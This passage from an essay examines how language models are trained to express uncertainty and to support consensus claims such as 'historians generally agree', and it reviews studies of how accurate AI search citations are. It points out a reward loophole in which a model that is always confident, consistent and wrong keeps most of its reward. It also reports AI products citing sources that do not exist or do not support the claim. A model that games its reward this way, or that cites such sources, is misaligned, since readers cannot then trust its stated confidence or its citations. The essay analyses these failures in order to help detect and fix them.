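Liu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training on numbers. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both adds the hedges and judges how certain they sound. If the model interprets "probably" unusually, it will do so in both roles, and the score won't reveal the error. In their human evaluation, people preferred the rewritten hedges to those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning at least 95% of the time, but they were judging variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability for the context, not whether the hedges conveyed the right level of confidence.

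Training for consistency has another loophole. A model can give the same answer every time and state full confidence, instead of adjusting its stated confidence to match its intrinsic confidence. In the reward above, a model that is always confident, consistent and wrong keeps all 12 points for faithfulness and loses only the two points for calibration and accuracy. The PopQA results suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale, because the trained models still showed a range of confidence, but developers who use such a reward should still check for it.

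*MetaFaith* suggests that the two usual targets can conflict, but the evidence for a general conflict is weak. Some methods for aligning confidence with accuracy sharply lowered faithfulness, and two of them produced scores between 0.10 and 0.29, which are suspiciously low. For an answer containing one claim, even the worst possible wording should average 0.25 if confidence covers the whole range, so many of the scores probably reflect gaps in the data. A third method, which rescales the model's probabilities, raised faithfulness in 8 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in 5.

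Band and colleagues' reward would be the easiest to adapt to expert opinion. After reading a passage about the New Deal, the simulated reader could estimate what share of economic historians accept a claim, and the reward could depend on how close the estimate is to a survey result. Writing "historians generally agree" about a disputed claim would then not increase the reward. The obstacle is a shortage of survey data. Whaples's questionnaire had only forty propositions, which might be enough for a small test but not for training.

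### Replacing the phrase with something checkable

A developer could instead train or instruct a model to avoid unsupported consensus claims and give the evidence for agreement. For example, the model could replace "Economists disagree about the New Deal" with "In a survey published in 1995, about half of the economists and 27% of the historians agreed that New Deal policies lengthened and deepened the Depression." The longer sentence adds details that the reader can look up.

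When nobody has run a survey, a chatbot could cite a review article that describes the state of the field. It could also name the scholars on each side, as one did for the battle near Târgoviște when told to preserve disputes. But names alone don't show how many scholars hold each view, so a reader who sees one historian named on each side may assume an even split when nearly everyone agrees with one of them.

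These replacements help only if the sources exist and support the sentence, and in AI products they often don't. In the Tow Center's test of AI search tools, 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. In a 2023 study of four AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Zhang and Liang, human checkers found that about 75% of citations supported their sentence and only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations. In the 2025 DeepTRACE study, citation accuracy still ranged from 40% to 80% between products, even in modes designed for research.

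None of these studies looked specifically at consensus claims, which are harder to support than most. A book arguing that the tariff worsened the Depression is evidence for that claim, but it is evidence that economic historians generally agree only if it also describes what other historians think. A grader who checks only whether the source discusses the tariff and reaches the same conclusion would approve the citation even if the book doesn't describe other historians' views.

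A proper check would establish whether the source exists, whether it supports the underlying claim, and whether it reports the opinion of the group named. Software could easily do much of the first part. The last part requires reading the source, but this is far easier than judging a whole field. Readers also don't have to guess what "generally" means in a model's output, because they can compare the sentence with the survey or review it cites.

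Search can help a model find such sources. If a search turns up an IPCC report, for instance, the model can name the report and repeat its confidence label. If the search finds no survey, assessment or review, the model can still make the historical claim, with a hedge if its evidence is weak, but it has no basis for adding that historians agree.
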